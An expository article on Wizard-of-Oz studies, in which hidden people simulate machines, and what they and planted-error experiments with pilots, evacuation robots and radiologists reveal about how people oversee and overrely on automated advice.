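# Simulating future AI with hidden humans to study oversight and reliance

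## What a Wizard-of-Oz study is and why it is used for systems that do not exist

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which people use a machine they believe is automatic, while a hidden person, the wizard, does some or all of its work. Researchers have used the method since the 1970s to study how people behave with systems that engineers cannot yet build. One such system is an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant that is better at a job than the person who has to catch its mistakes. Nobody can observe how well people supervise this assistant until it exists, and if they supervise it badly, hospitals, software companies or the general public may already be using it when the problem is discovered.

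Designers of conversational computer systems ran into the same difficulty decades ago. *Design by simulation*, a chapter in a 1997 handbook from EAGLES, a European group on standards for language technology, calls it a "vicious circle". Designers need to know how people talk to a machine before they can build one that can converse, but they cannot know this until the machine exists. Studying conversations between people does not solve the problem, because people may well talk differently to a computer. Studying how people use existing systems does not solve it either. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg point out in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993) that people adapt to whatever they are talking to, so such a study mostly records how they cope with the limitations of those systems.

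The argument also applies to supervision. Someone who has spent a year with an assistant that makes an obvious blunder every few minutes has learned to watch for obvious blunders. That habit is a poor guide to how they would supervise an assistant that errs twice a month in ways only a specialist would notice.

### What happens in a study

A calendar program from the early 1980s illustrates the method. Kelley, in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), wanted to know what people with little computer experience would type to a program that understood English as well as a person does. He sat each participant at a terminal, gave them a two-page overview, and asked them to enter at least ten of their own appointments for the next two weeks. Participants saw an ordinary screen and keyboard, but their messages went to Kelley in another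 room, where he supplied the replies that the unfinished program could not. A second terminal, which the participants didn't know about, showed him each keystroke as they typed, so he could start on a reply before the message was complete.

A Wizard-of-Oz study also needs a cover story. Kelley told participants that he would be next door "keeping more or less of an eye on the printout", and that they could call him on an intercom. This was true, but he left out that the system's answers might come from him. Other cover stories take more acting. *The Wizard of Oz (WOz) experiment* (Porcheron, 2020) describes a study of a voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner that needed two researchers. One hid, listened and steered the robot. The other stood beside the participant and explained whatever happened as the robot's own doing. When the equipment failed, the two had to improvise a repair without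 revealing that a person was controlling the robot.

The wizard has to be as quick and consistent as a machine, which is hard. For a simulated travel agency, Dahlbäck and colleagues wrote about 40 pages of ready-made replies, which the wizard picked from menus, and added a shortcut that sent "Wait ..." as soon as a question arrived. The menus also prevented small spelling mistakes that would have revealed a human typist. Even so, the researchers ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions for some applications before they were satisfied. They had particular trouble with systems that give advice, because a wizard struggles to give the same answer to similar questions from different people, or even from the same person. This is a problem for oversight research, which is mostly interested in assistants that give advice.

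One remedy is to base the wizard's rules on practice. EAGLES's *Wizard of Oz* (1997), a short checklist from the same handbook, recommends an exploratory phase in which the wizard answers freely and logs everything, followed by a script, based on those logs, that the wizard must follow. Recent studies also automate the parts of the wizard's role that people do badly. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), software read the wizard's typed messages aloud in a synthetic voice, and the wizard could play a sound to indicate that the agent was "processing". The wizard could ask questions and offer hints and suggestions, but was instructed not to tell the participant directly what to do.

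The wizard's mistakes also need rules. According to *Design by simulation*, a wizard who plays a speech recogniser should make errors of the same kind and at the same rate as the future system, yet a person can hardly mishear a random 5% of words on purpose. Dahlbäck and colleagues gave their wizards no particular limitation to imitate, because they thought nobody could say with confidence what future systems would be unable to do. That is reasonable in a study of how people phrase their questions, but a study of oversight would then lack the errors that participants are there to catch. Researchers studying oversight therefore have to decide how often the imaginary assistant makes mistakes, and how visible they are, without an existing system to copy.

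The session ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers reveal the deception, explain why they thought it necessary and find out whether the participant had guessed. Dahlbäck and colleagues also offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. Fraser and Gilbert, in an earlier review of the method, had objected on ethical grounds to deceiving people about whom they are talking to. The debriefing was part of the reply, along with the argument that the deception is necessary because people change their language when they think they are addressing a computer. They seem to have little conscious control over these changes, so asking them to pretend would not produce the same data. None of the participants in the first series of studies saw through the simulation. In a later series of 60 dialogues, two people voiced suspicions, but half of the 60 knew from the start that they were dealing with a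 person, so the fairer figure is two in 30.

### Where the method came from

The practice predates its name by some years. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, trace it to 1971, when Erdmann and Neal evaluated a self-service airline ticket machine in which a human operator handled the communication with the booking system. In 1975 Malhotra simulated what he called a "perfect" system for answering managers' questions in ordinary English. The experimenter composed the answers from a database and his own knowledge, and few participants realised this until he told them. Malhotra's is the early experiment closest to the study of future AI, because its purpose was to give people something better than any existing machine.

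Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, trace the formal method to Alphonse Chapanis's communications laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where researchers conceived it in 1975 as the "experimenter in the loop" technique. A team at IBM soon used a similar arrangement to simulate a typewriter that took dictation. John Kelley, a doctoral student of Chapanis's who wrote the calendar study, came up with the name. Green and Wei-Haas report that he thought of it at a seminar, when someone asked what would happen if the participant saw the experimenter. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, dates the term to around 1980 and adds that a real curtain hid him, like the screen that hides the wizard in L. Frank Baum's novel.

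Kelley played the wizard only temporarily. Over 15 participants, he improved the program after each session and stepped in less and less, until it could run without him for six new people. It then handled between 86% and 97% of their requests correctly, depending on what counted as an error. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026), a critique of robotics research, treats replacing the wizard with software as the method's original purpose and complains that robot studies have largely lost sight of that purpose. When code takes over part of the wizard's work and performance does not drop, the developers learn that their simulation was realistic. Researchers studying how people oversee an assistant that nobody can build yet cannot make this check, so they need other evidence that their simulation is realistic.

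### Four ways to supply the assistant

Researchers can study how people use a capable assistant without hiding a live operator. They can choose among four designs, which differ in who produces the output and what the participant believes about it.

In a classic Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human operator, the wizard, can respond live to whatever the participant does, including things nobody foresaw. The method is limited by the wizard's slowness, fatigue, inconsistency and gaps in knowledge. Wizards can now use models to help them. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a researcher secretly played an assistant for 14 people exploring a data dashboard. The researcher sometimes had the language model GPT-4o draft a message, then edited it before sending.

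In the scripted design, researchers prepare the output in advance and present it as the work of an AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, a confederate played prerecorded messages in a robotic voice in a fixed order, while participants believed that an autonomous system was judging the same cases. A script makes it easy for researchers to plant errors in the output. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a flight simulation with a monitoring aid that failed to flag six events and gave wrong directions at six others. Everyone given the aid encounters the same errors, which makes participants easy to compare. However, a participant who doubts a scripted answer usually cannot question it.

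A third possibility is a stand-in whom participants know to be human. This deceives nobody, so it falls outside the Wizard-of-Oz method proper, but it can still be informative. Half of the 60 participants in a study by Dahlbäck and colleagues knew they were dealing with a person. In a 1993 study by Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, people taught repetitive computer tasks to "Turvy", an agent played openly by a researcher who spoke in clipped sentences and a mechanical tone. Pettersson and Wik report that participants spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the other researcher in the room, and referred to Turvy and the man playing him as two separate beings. People seem able to go along with a fiction they know about, but it is much less certain that they would trust, doubt and check the stand-in as they would a machine. The design is safest for studying the capability gap, meaning how much better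 the assistant is at the task than the person overseeing it, because a human expert really does know more than a novice, whether or not the novice believes the expert is a machine.

Finally, researchers can use a real model. Its errors are then real rather than invented, but its abilities are limited to those of current technology. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts 15 studies that used an actual system and seven that simulated one, among 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. The paper accepts simulation as an established strategy but warns that it may not reproduce how a realistic AI behaves or how people respond to it. This warning is fair but hard to act on when the assistant being studied is beyond the current state of the art, because no real version exists. A partial solution is to recruit participants who know less than a current model does,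 which creates a knowledge gap without simulating one.

### Trust, reliance and error

Oversight here means that a person, the overseer, judges what an assistant does and can correct or stop it. Similarly, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk systems be supplied to users in a form that lets overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

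*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when things are uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust influences but does not fully determine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, while a person with a deadline may accept an answer from a program they do not much trust. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

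Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its output when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that overreliance is harder to measure with language models, because an answer may be partly right or may concern a matter, such as personal advice, that has no agreed correct answer.

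Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking, is one cause of overreliance. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error it can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong automated advice without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a programmer makes an omission error by releasing a program with a security hole because an automatic code reviewer gave no warning, and a commission error by deleting a necessary line because the reviewer recommended it.

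People also overrely for reasons that have little to do with bias. An overseer may check an answer carefully and still accept it because they lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. This matters more as the capability gap widens, and its remedies differ from those for bias. A reminder to be vigilant may help an overseer who did not check the answer, but it does not help one who checked and could not tell it was wrong.

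### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its user accepts 88 of the right answers and replaces the other two with wrong ones. The user also accepts eight of the ten wrong answers and corrects the other two.

| | Assistant right (90) | Assistant wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 88, final answer right | 8, final answer wrong |
| User rejects | 2, final answer wrong | 2, final answer right |

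The pair ends with 88 + 2 = 90 right answers, the same as the assistant would have scored alone. Overreliance is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and underreliance is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. The user caught two mistakes but introduced two new ones, so on balance they added nothing as a safeguard.

The total score does not show any of this. A user who accepted every answer would also score 90, with overreliance of 100%. So would a user who corrected all ten errors but wrongly changed ten correct answers, with overreliance of zero and underreliance of 11%. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither accuracy nor the rate of agreement with the AI shows whether people relied on it appropriately. Yet of the 22 studies they reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance.

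The 80% is also based on only ten cases. With an assistant that is right 99 times in 100, the same session would contain a single error, and the overreliance rate could only be zero or 100%. Researchers usually address this by planting errors, but that makes the assistant less reliable than the one it represents.

Even a sound overreliance rate doesn't measure how much harm the assistant did. Suppose the user wrote down an answer to each question before seeing the assistant's, and was right on four of the ten that the assistant got wrong. The user kept two of those four answers and abandoned the other two. The other six errors they accepted were on questions they had already got wrong. So only two of the eight errors the user accepted replaced a correct answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer. This makes the analysis possible, but it also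 makes people think before they see the advice, which many users of a real assistant would not do.

Researchers cannot tell from any of these figures whether the user skipped the check or made it and missed the error. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, which gives researchers some evidence of which happened. This method is easy to combine with a hidden wizard. In the 2026 dashboard study, participants thought aloud while the researcher playing the assistant listened in and decided when to interrupt.

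## The simulated listening typewriter

The listening typewriter, which types what a person says, is one of the older simulated machines that engineers later built. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing Letters with a Simulated Listening Typewriter*, tested the idea at IBM when no computer could take dictation reliably. Most phones now can, so the simulation's predictions can be checked against later experience.

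### Dictating letters to a hidden typist

Gould and his colleagues wanted to know how limited a listening typewriter could be and still be useful. Participants composed business letters by speaking, and a typist in another room keyed in their words, which appeared on a screen. The researchers varied two things that were difficult for speech recognisers of the time. In some conditions participants had to pause after every word (isolated speech), and in others they could talk normally (continuous speech). The simulated machine's vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited.

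*The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication* (Cohen and Oviatt, 1994) reports that the participants included novices and people experienced in dictation. They also wrote letters by hand and dictated letters to a person in the usual way, so the researchers could compare speed and satisfaction. Participants were as satisfied with the simulated machine as with the alternatives, and Gould's team concluded that it would probably be no less efficient. The team thought even a machine that needed a pause after each word might be useful if its vocabulary was large.

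Cohen and Oviatt add that the researchers told participants they were speaking to a person. Participants couldn't see the typist but knew there was one, so this was not strictly a Wizard-of-Oz study, although it often appears in lists of them.

Gould's earlier research suggests why the methods performed so similarly. *Writing, dictating, and speaking letters* (1978) found that novices could learn within a few hours to dictate as quickly and as well as they wrote, and that planning took about two-thirds of composition time whatever the method. If so, a machine that typed instantly could save at most the remaining third, making people one and a half times as fast. In *How experts dictate* (1978), Gould found that experienced dictators were about 20% faster than novices on routine letters but no faster on complex ones. He concluded that composing is the basic skill and that the method matters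 much less.

### Removing the typist's speed limit

In *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines*, Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987) considered the typist the weak point of the simulation. A good typist manages 60 to 70 words a minute, but people usually talk at 150 to 200. Anyone who spoke naturally would speak faster than the machine could transcribe, and might start speaking differently to suit it. A slow wizard can distort many kinds of study, but here the slowness affected what the researchers were measuring.

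Newell's group at the University of Dundee replaced the typist with an operator trained on the Palantype, a shorthand machine. Engineers had already used shorthand machines to display speech as text for deaf people, because no other manual device could keep up with speech, according to *A comparison of palantype and stenograph*. A computer turned the shorthand into ordinary spelling almost immediately, with about 95% accuracy. Participants sat in what looked like a normal office, with a microphone and a large screen but no keyboard. The operator listened through earphones in another room.

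*Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (Murray, Arnott and colleagues, 1990) describes eight formal experiments the group ran between 1986 and 1990. The first repeated part of Gould's study, with similarly basic editing commands. Even with the faster operator, participants produced 7.9 words of finished text a minute, fewer than Gould's participants had, and all of them rated the system worse than writing.

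Later experiments changed the editing commands, the tasks and the equipment, but speech remained slow:

| Experiment and method | Finished words per minute |
|---|---|
| First: speech, basic editing | 7.9 |
| Second, 22 students: speech, basic editing | 10.9 |
| Second, same students: handwriting | 17.9 |
| Fourth, five retired executives: speech, editing commands in ordinary English | 4.6 |
| Sixth, six people: speech, moving the cursor by voice | 5.1 |
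| Sixth, same people: speech, moving the cursor with a mouse | 6.0 |
| Sixth, same people: speech, moving the cursor by touch screen | 7.9 |
| Seventh, two people: keyboard and pointing | 13.9 |
| Seventh, same people: keyboard and pointing, with speech added | 12.8 |

The shorthand machine made so little difference because people spoke slowly. The rate of finished text is the speaking rate multiplied by the share of spoken words that survive into the document. In the first experiment only 38% survived, so people must have been speaking at about 21 words a minute. In the second they spoke at 27. Both figures are less than half an ordinary typist's speed. They are averages that include pauses, so a typist might still have fallen behind during a quick burst, but typing speed can't have been the main thing holding people back.

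The Dundee researchers first suspected that the primitive editor was slowing dictation. Participants had been speaking a word or two at a time, apparently to avoid having to make corrections. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants to ignore errors, and for one document they removed the editing commands. They expected people to speak faster without the commands, but speech slowed from 27 words a minute to 21.5 because participants took more care to avoid mistakes they could not correct.

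Handwriting easily beat speech in that experiment, which is hard to reconcile with Gould's finding that the methods were about equal. The tasks may explain some of the difference. The students were summarising documents, which probably takes less planning than composing a letter, and the speed of the method matters more when people spend less time planning. The participants also differed, since Gould's were office workers rather than students.

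Gould's openness about the typist may also have helped his machine's ratings. The Dundee group told half of the people in their first experiment about the operator and let the other half believe that the machine was fully automatic. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), their separate account of this work, treats what participants were told as an important variable. The people who knew about the operator rated the system higher and were more impressed by it. Perhaps they admired the operator's skill or more readily forgave a person's mistakes. Gould's participants also knew that a person was typing. This cannot be the whole explanation, since even the Dundee participants who knew about the operator preferred writing. But the difference in ratings is a reason not to assume that people will judge a machine as they judge a human stand-in.

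### Correcting text by voice

For the fourth experiment, the Dundee group added software that understood editing commands in ordinary English, such as "Delete the third word on this line". They had hoped this would make editing easier, but people found it hard to invent commands when they could say anything. In an earlier test with 20 people, most had resorted to a terse style that resembled a computer language. The finished version correctly carried out only half of the commands that the five retired executives gave it in the first session, although the executives improved with practice.

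Some of the executives became impatient and sent commands without checking them, which created new errors and wasted more of their time. Users of real dictation software, which did not exist until years later, had the same trouble. In *Speech Error Correction*, Larson and Mowatt (2003) report that 32% of corrections were needed to fix problems that an earlier correction had caused.

The executives liked the system even though they produced fewer than five finished words a minute with it. At the start they rated it, on average, a little better than writing, and at the end they rated it better than writing. The three who completed all ten sessions enjoyed the challenge of mastering it. In other studies, too, people's opinions did not match their performance. Gould's novices dictated as well as they wrote but did not believe it. In a Dundee experiment that varied when the text appeared on the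 screen, people who dictated first and edited afterwards spent longer dictating but thought they had spent longer editing.

In the eighth experiment, editing did take longer. Eleven people used the speech-driven system, a simple keyboard editor, their usual word processor and a dictating machine whose output they then edited. The speech-driven system was significantly slower than the other three. Most people spent about five minutes dictating a draft and then 17 correcting it. They made an average of 44 edits per document, compared with 15 on the simple keyboard editor.

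Some of those edits corrected the simulation's mistakes. At 95% accuracy, one word in 20 is wrong, so a better recogniser would have left less to fix. Cohen and Oviatt describe tests in which F-16 pilots performed best when the machine recognised more than 95% of their words. Below 90%, the effort of correcting errors outweighed the benefit. Murray and colleagues doubted that accuracy was the only obstacle, because moving around a text and pointing to a word are awkward by voice. They expected people to accept speech-only typewriters when their hands weren't free, but probably not otherwise.

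### What potential customers said

Newell and colleagues describe a 1987 market research study in which Johnson showed groups of potential customers a video of someone who appeared to be using a listening typewriter. People valued the machine much more highly immediately after the video than they did after discussing it with one another.

The discussion may have raised practical objections that viewers had not thought of on their own, or a few sceptics may have swayed the rest. Either way, the first reaction was a poor measure of demand. Newell and colleagues suspected that people who said they wanted a listening typewriter were picturing an ideal secretary, who types what the author meant to say rather than what the author said. The speech recognisers then in development would not have done that, however accurate they became.

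### After recognition worked

Dictation software that could follow fluent speech went on sale in the late 1990s. *The writing processes and learning strategies of initial users of speech recognition* (Leijten and Van Waes, 2003) reviews how people used it. In a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues, new users had great difficulty correcting errors by voice, yet persisted with it much longer than the researchers expected. Leijten and Van Waes point out that those users had just been trained to correct by voice and knew they were being watched, which may explain their persistence.

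Real software also made mistakes that were easy to overlook. Speech recognisers usually produce correctly spelled wrong words, rather than the misspellings typists often make, so writers had to read their text with extra care. A simulation without such errors can look better than the eventual product. In *Evaluating Speech-Based Composition Methods*, Reece and Cumming used a hidden typist to simulate a "Listening Word Processor". Leijten and Van Waes report that, in an experiment with 30 children aged 10 to 12, the texts written this way were generally better than those the children wrote by hand or dictated without seeing the words. The typist's text contained no recognition errors, so the experiment showed that seeing one's words while dictating can help, but not how much it would help if some of the words were wrong.

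By 2022 most mobile devices had speech recognition, but Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) judged in *Typist Experiment* that people were still far less willing to enter text by speaking than by typing. Speaking was much faster, but users usually had to go back to the keyboard to review and edit. In one study they cite, people spent about two-thirds of their time correcting dictation errors. In another, blind users entered text five times faster by speech than by keyboard, but spent 80% of the total time editing.

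Gould's main prediction, that people can compose by voice with little training, therefore held up. The Dundee group more accurately predicted what would limit its use, even though their shorthand operator was nothing like the software that eventually did the job. They identified the problem because it came mostly from the task. A writer has to find the wrong word and explain what should replace it, whoever or whatever does the typing.

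Neither group could learn much about habits. Gould tested people who were new to the machine, and the longest Dundee experiment ran for ten sessions with five retired men. Leijten and Van Waes had real software, so they could observe 20 lawyers and academics for about a month as they wrote documents for their jobs. Gould had already seen that ability does not determine what people choose. *How Authors Think about Their Writing, Dictating, and Speaking* starts from the question of why people do not dictate more often if they do it as well as they write.

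The Dundee participants also worked alone in a room, and Murray and colleagues warned that people might feel inhibited about dictating in a real office, where coworkers could hear them. The participants did not have to pay for the machine either, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they would have bought one at any particular price.

Liu and colleagues went back to an openly human typist. They argue that people in a Wizard-of-Oz study hold back because of what they assume a machine can do. In each of ten pairs, one person composed a short text aloud while the other typed it, and then they swapped roles. Knowing that the typist was human, the pairs worked more freely. Typists corrected mistakes without being asked, suggested ideas and sometimes made changes that the writer had not requested. This is close to the ideal secretary that Newell and colleagues thought customers had in mind,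 and language models can now do much of the same work. Writers can spot transcription errors by reading, because they know what they said, but when an assistant adds something of its own, they have to judge whether it is right.

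## Advice with planted errors: pilots, robots and radiologists

To test whether people notice when an assistant is wrong, researchers need to know when it is wrong, and the surest way is to plant the errors themselves. They can script advice that participants believe comes from a machine, insert errors at chosen points, and record how often people follow the wrong advice.

Following a planted error means different things depending on what participants could have checked. In a flight simulator, someone who doubts the machine can look at a gauge that is always right, so a person who follows bad advice either did not look or disregarded what they saw. A radiologist who doubts a machine's reading of a mammogram has only the image and their own training to go on, and may study the image carefully and still get it wrong. The error schedule, meaning how many errors there are and when they come,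 also matters, because people who get a long run of good advice before the first mistake have some reason to stop checking.

### Watching instruments with an automatic aid

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people stop watching a machine that always behaves the same way. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. It missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

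After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine's reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, which suggests that constant reliability, not just high reliability, made people complacent. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing made no difference.

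Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked whether people would miss fewer events without automation. In their 1999 experiment, which Skitka also describes in her report to NASA, 80 students used a similar simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed each waypoint on a map, and pressed another whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of the students also had an automatic aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

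The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen each time.

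Yet students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students working alone. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it raised accuracy from about 82% to 94%. On the 12 where it failed, it lowered accuracy from nearly 99% to about 47%. Based on these averages, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed, so it would stop improving overall accuracy if it failed on roughly one event in five.

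The estimate is rough. It assumes that students would treat a worse aid the same way, when they would probably trust it less. Skitka also counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even an incorrect one, which makes the students working alone look better than they were. The total counts all errors equally, although on a real aircraft a missed engine fire would matter far more than a late radio call.

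### Following a robot through smoke

Students in a simulator have little to lose by obeying the machine. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to make people feel that they had something to lose. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, where part of the team worked, reports in *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each person to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article.

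For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was in the other direction and had exit signs.

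All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

According to GTRI, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, so this was a Wizard-of-Oz study. The researcher seems to have had a narrow role, since the detours were planned and the robot only had to stand and point in the smoke. Unlike Kelley, who invented replies for his calendar program, the researcher did not have to respond to whatever a participant might say. The method worked here because the robot only had to look capable of moving around a building.

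Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether its earlier errors made anyone more hesitant. None of the 13 people who saw those errors refused to follow, but with a group that small, the true refusal rate could be as high as one in five. In smaller follow-up tests with more serious failures, volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still went where it pointed, towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

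This surprised the researchers, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also considered whether the volunteers knew they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

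The last of these is hard to dismiss. Participants whom a robot has already led to one room have good reason to think that its next instruction is also part of the study. A comparison group guided by a person, or by an illuminated arrow pointing the same way, would have shown how much of the obedience depended on the guide being a robot.

### Radiologists and an AI that did not exist

The students and the robot's followers were not experts in their tasks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists of varying experience. Each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category that the researchers said came from an AI system.

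The radiologists' first ten images were a training set in which every suggestion was right (HealthDay, 2023). Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of expertise did worse on the images with wrong suggestions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), which publishes the journal the study appeared in. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that very experienced radiologists chose the right category for less than half of these images (45.5%), about 36 percentage points below their score with correct suggestions. Moderately experienced radiologists were right on 24.8%, so experience seems to have given some protection.

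The figures compare wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that the correct suggestions gave. The error schedule was also misleading, since the system was right ten times out of ten and then wrong almost a third of the time. A radiologist who is undecided between two neighbouring categories can reasonably defer to a system with a good record, so not every change of mind is a failure. Still, the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead trained professionals, and anyone planning to use experts as overseers has to take that into account.

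### Why people follow the machine

Divided attention is the explanation with the most direct support. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks, the problem disappeared. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), gives attention the central role and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same processes.

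The students without an aid had the same joystick to handle and missed almost nothing, so being busy is not enough to explain Skitka's result. The aid must have changed what people attended to. It is unclear how they used the attention it saved, because they did not steer significantly better than the other students and reported putting in just as much effort.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that used eye-tracking to observe radiologists more directly. When an AI system wrongly marked some mammograms as clear of cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixated less and for shorter periods on these images. This suggests that they had not searched very thoroughly for at least some of the cancers they missed, although someone may also look only briefly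 because they wrongly think an image is easy.

People may also stop looking because they have come to trust the machine. This fits Dratsch's ten correct suggestions and Parasuraman's steady routine, which lulled people. It fits Skitka's students less well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students thought it announced only about 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Someone who believes that nearly one instruction in five is wrong has good reason to check a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen.

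Differences between the students do suggest that trust played a part. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), so those who trusted it less did better. Skitka's text presents the result as a paradox in which the people who trusted the aid most made the fewest errors, but the estimates were of how often the aid failed. Cause and effect could run either way, because a student who keeps checking the gauges will discover more of the aid's mistakes.

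A third possibility is deference: people see the contrary evidence but assume the machine is right. Skitka tested this with written scenarios given to 200 students. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with smoke in the cabin. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The researchers asked the students 18 times which engine to turn off, changing the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges each time.

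The students went with whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had obeyed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and discounted them.

That is plausible, but the scenarios made deference unlikely. Students saw both reliabilities as numbers, were under no time pressure, and had never worked with the computer. The people who followed the robot are a counterexample, if the emergency felt real to them, because they knew where they had come in and still went the other way.

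In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power station, only one source called for action and the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to follow the source that called for action. At the power station, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges indicated a shutdown. These averages are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, so students preferred acting, rather than following the computer. In the simulator, wrong instructions generally called for action when the gauges showed no need for it, so some of the students' apparent trust in the computer may have been a readiness to act.

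The last explanation is diffused responsibility, the feeling that the machine is accountable for part of the job. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The correlation with commission errors (0.66) was the strongest in the study. But the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

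To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time and record where people look. If errors come from a shortage of attention, they should stop when participants have nothing else to do. Trust should grow with every correct answer and drop after a mistake that participants notice, so researchers could vary the number of correct answers before the first mistake. To test deference, they could attribute the same wrong advice to someone else, such as a junior colleague. To test responsibility, they could change who has to answer for the result while keeping everything on the screen the same.

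Asking people afterwards whether they checked the advice is a poor substitute for planting errors in it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots, when describing how they had reached their decisions in a simulator, were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot with such a memory would report having checked the advice even if they had not.

### What reduced the errors

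Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single fault in the user. They argue that this leads organisations to prefer training and new procedures, which address only some of the causes. The trials of remedies mostly support this view.

Skitka tried several remedies at once on 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. A third of them learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another third learned that they must. The rest also heard about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

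Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The on-screen reminder and the second crew member made no difference. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to work through, so their attention was often elsewhere, as it might be in a real cockpit.

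No remedy reduced omission errors, which makes sense if the main problem is attention. A well-trained user who receives a wrong instruction at least knows there is something to check. When the aid misses an event, the user gets no such signal and can catch the event only by watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over.

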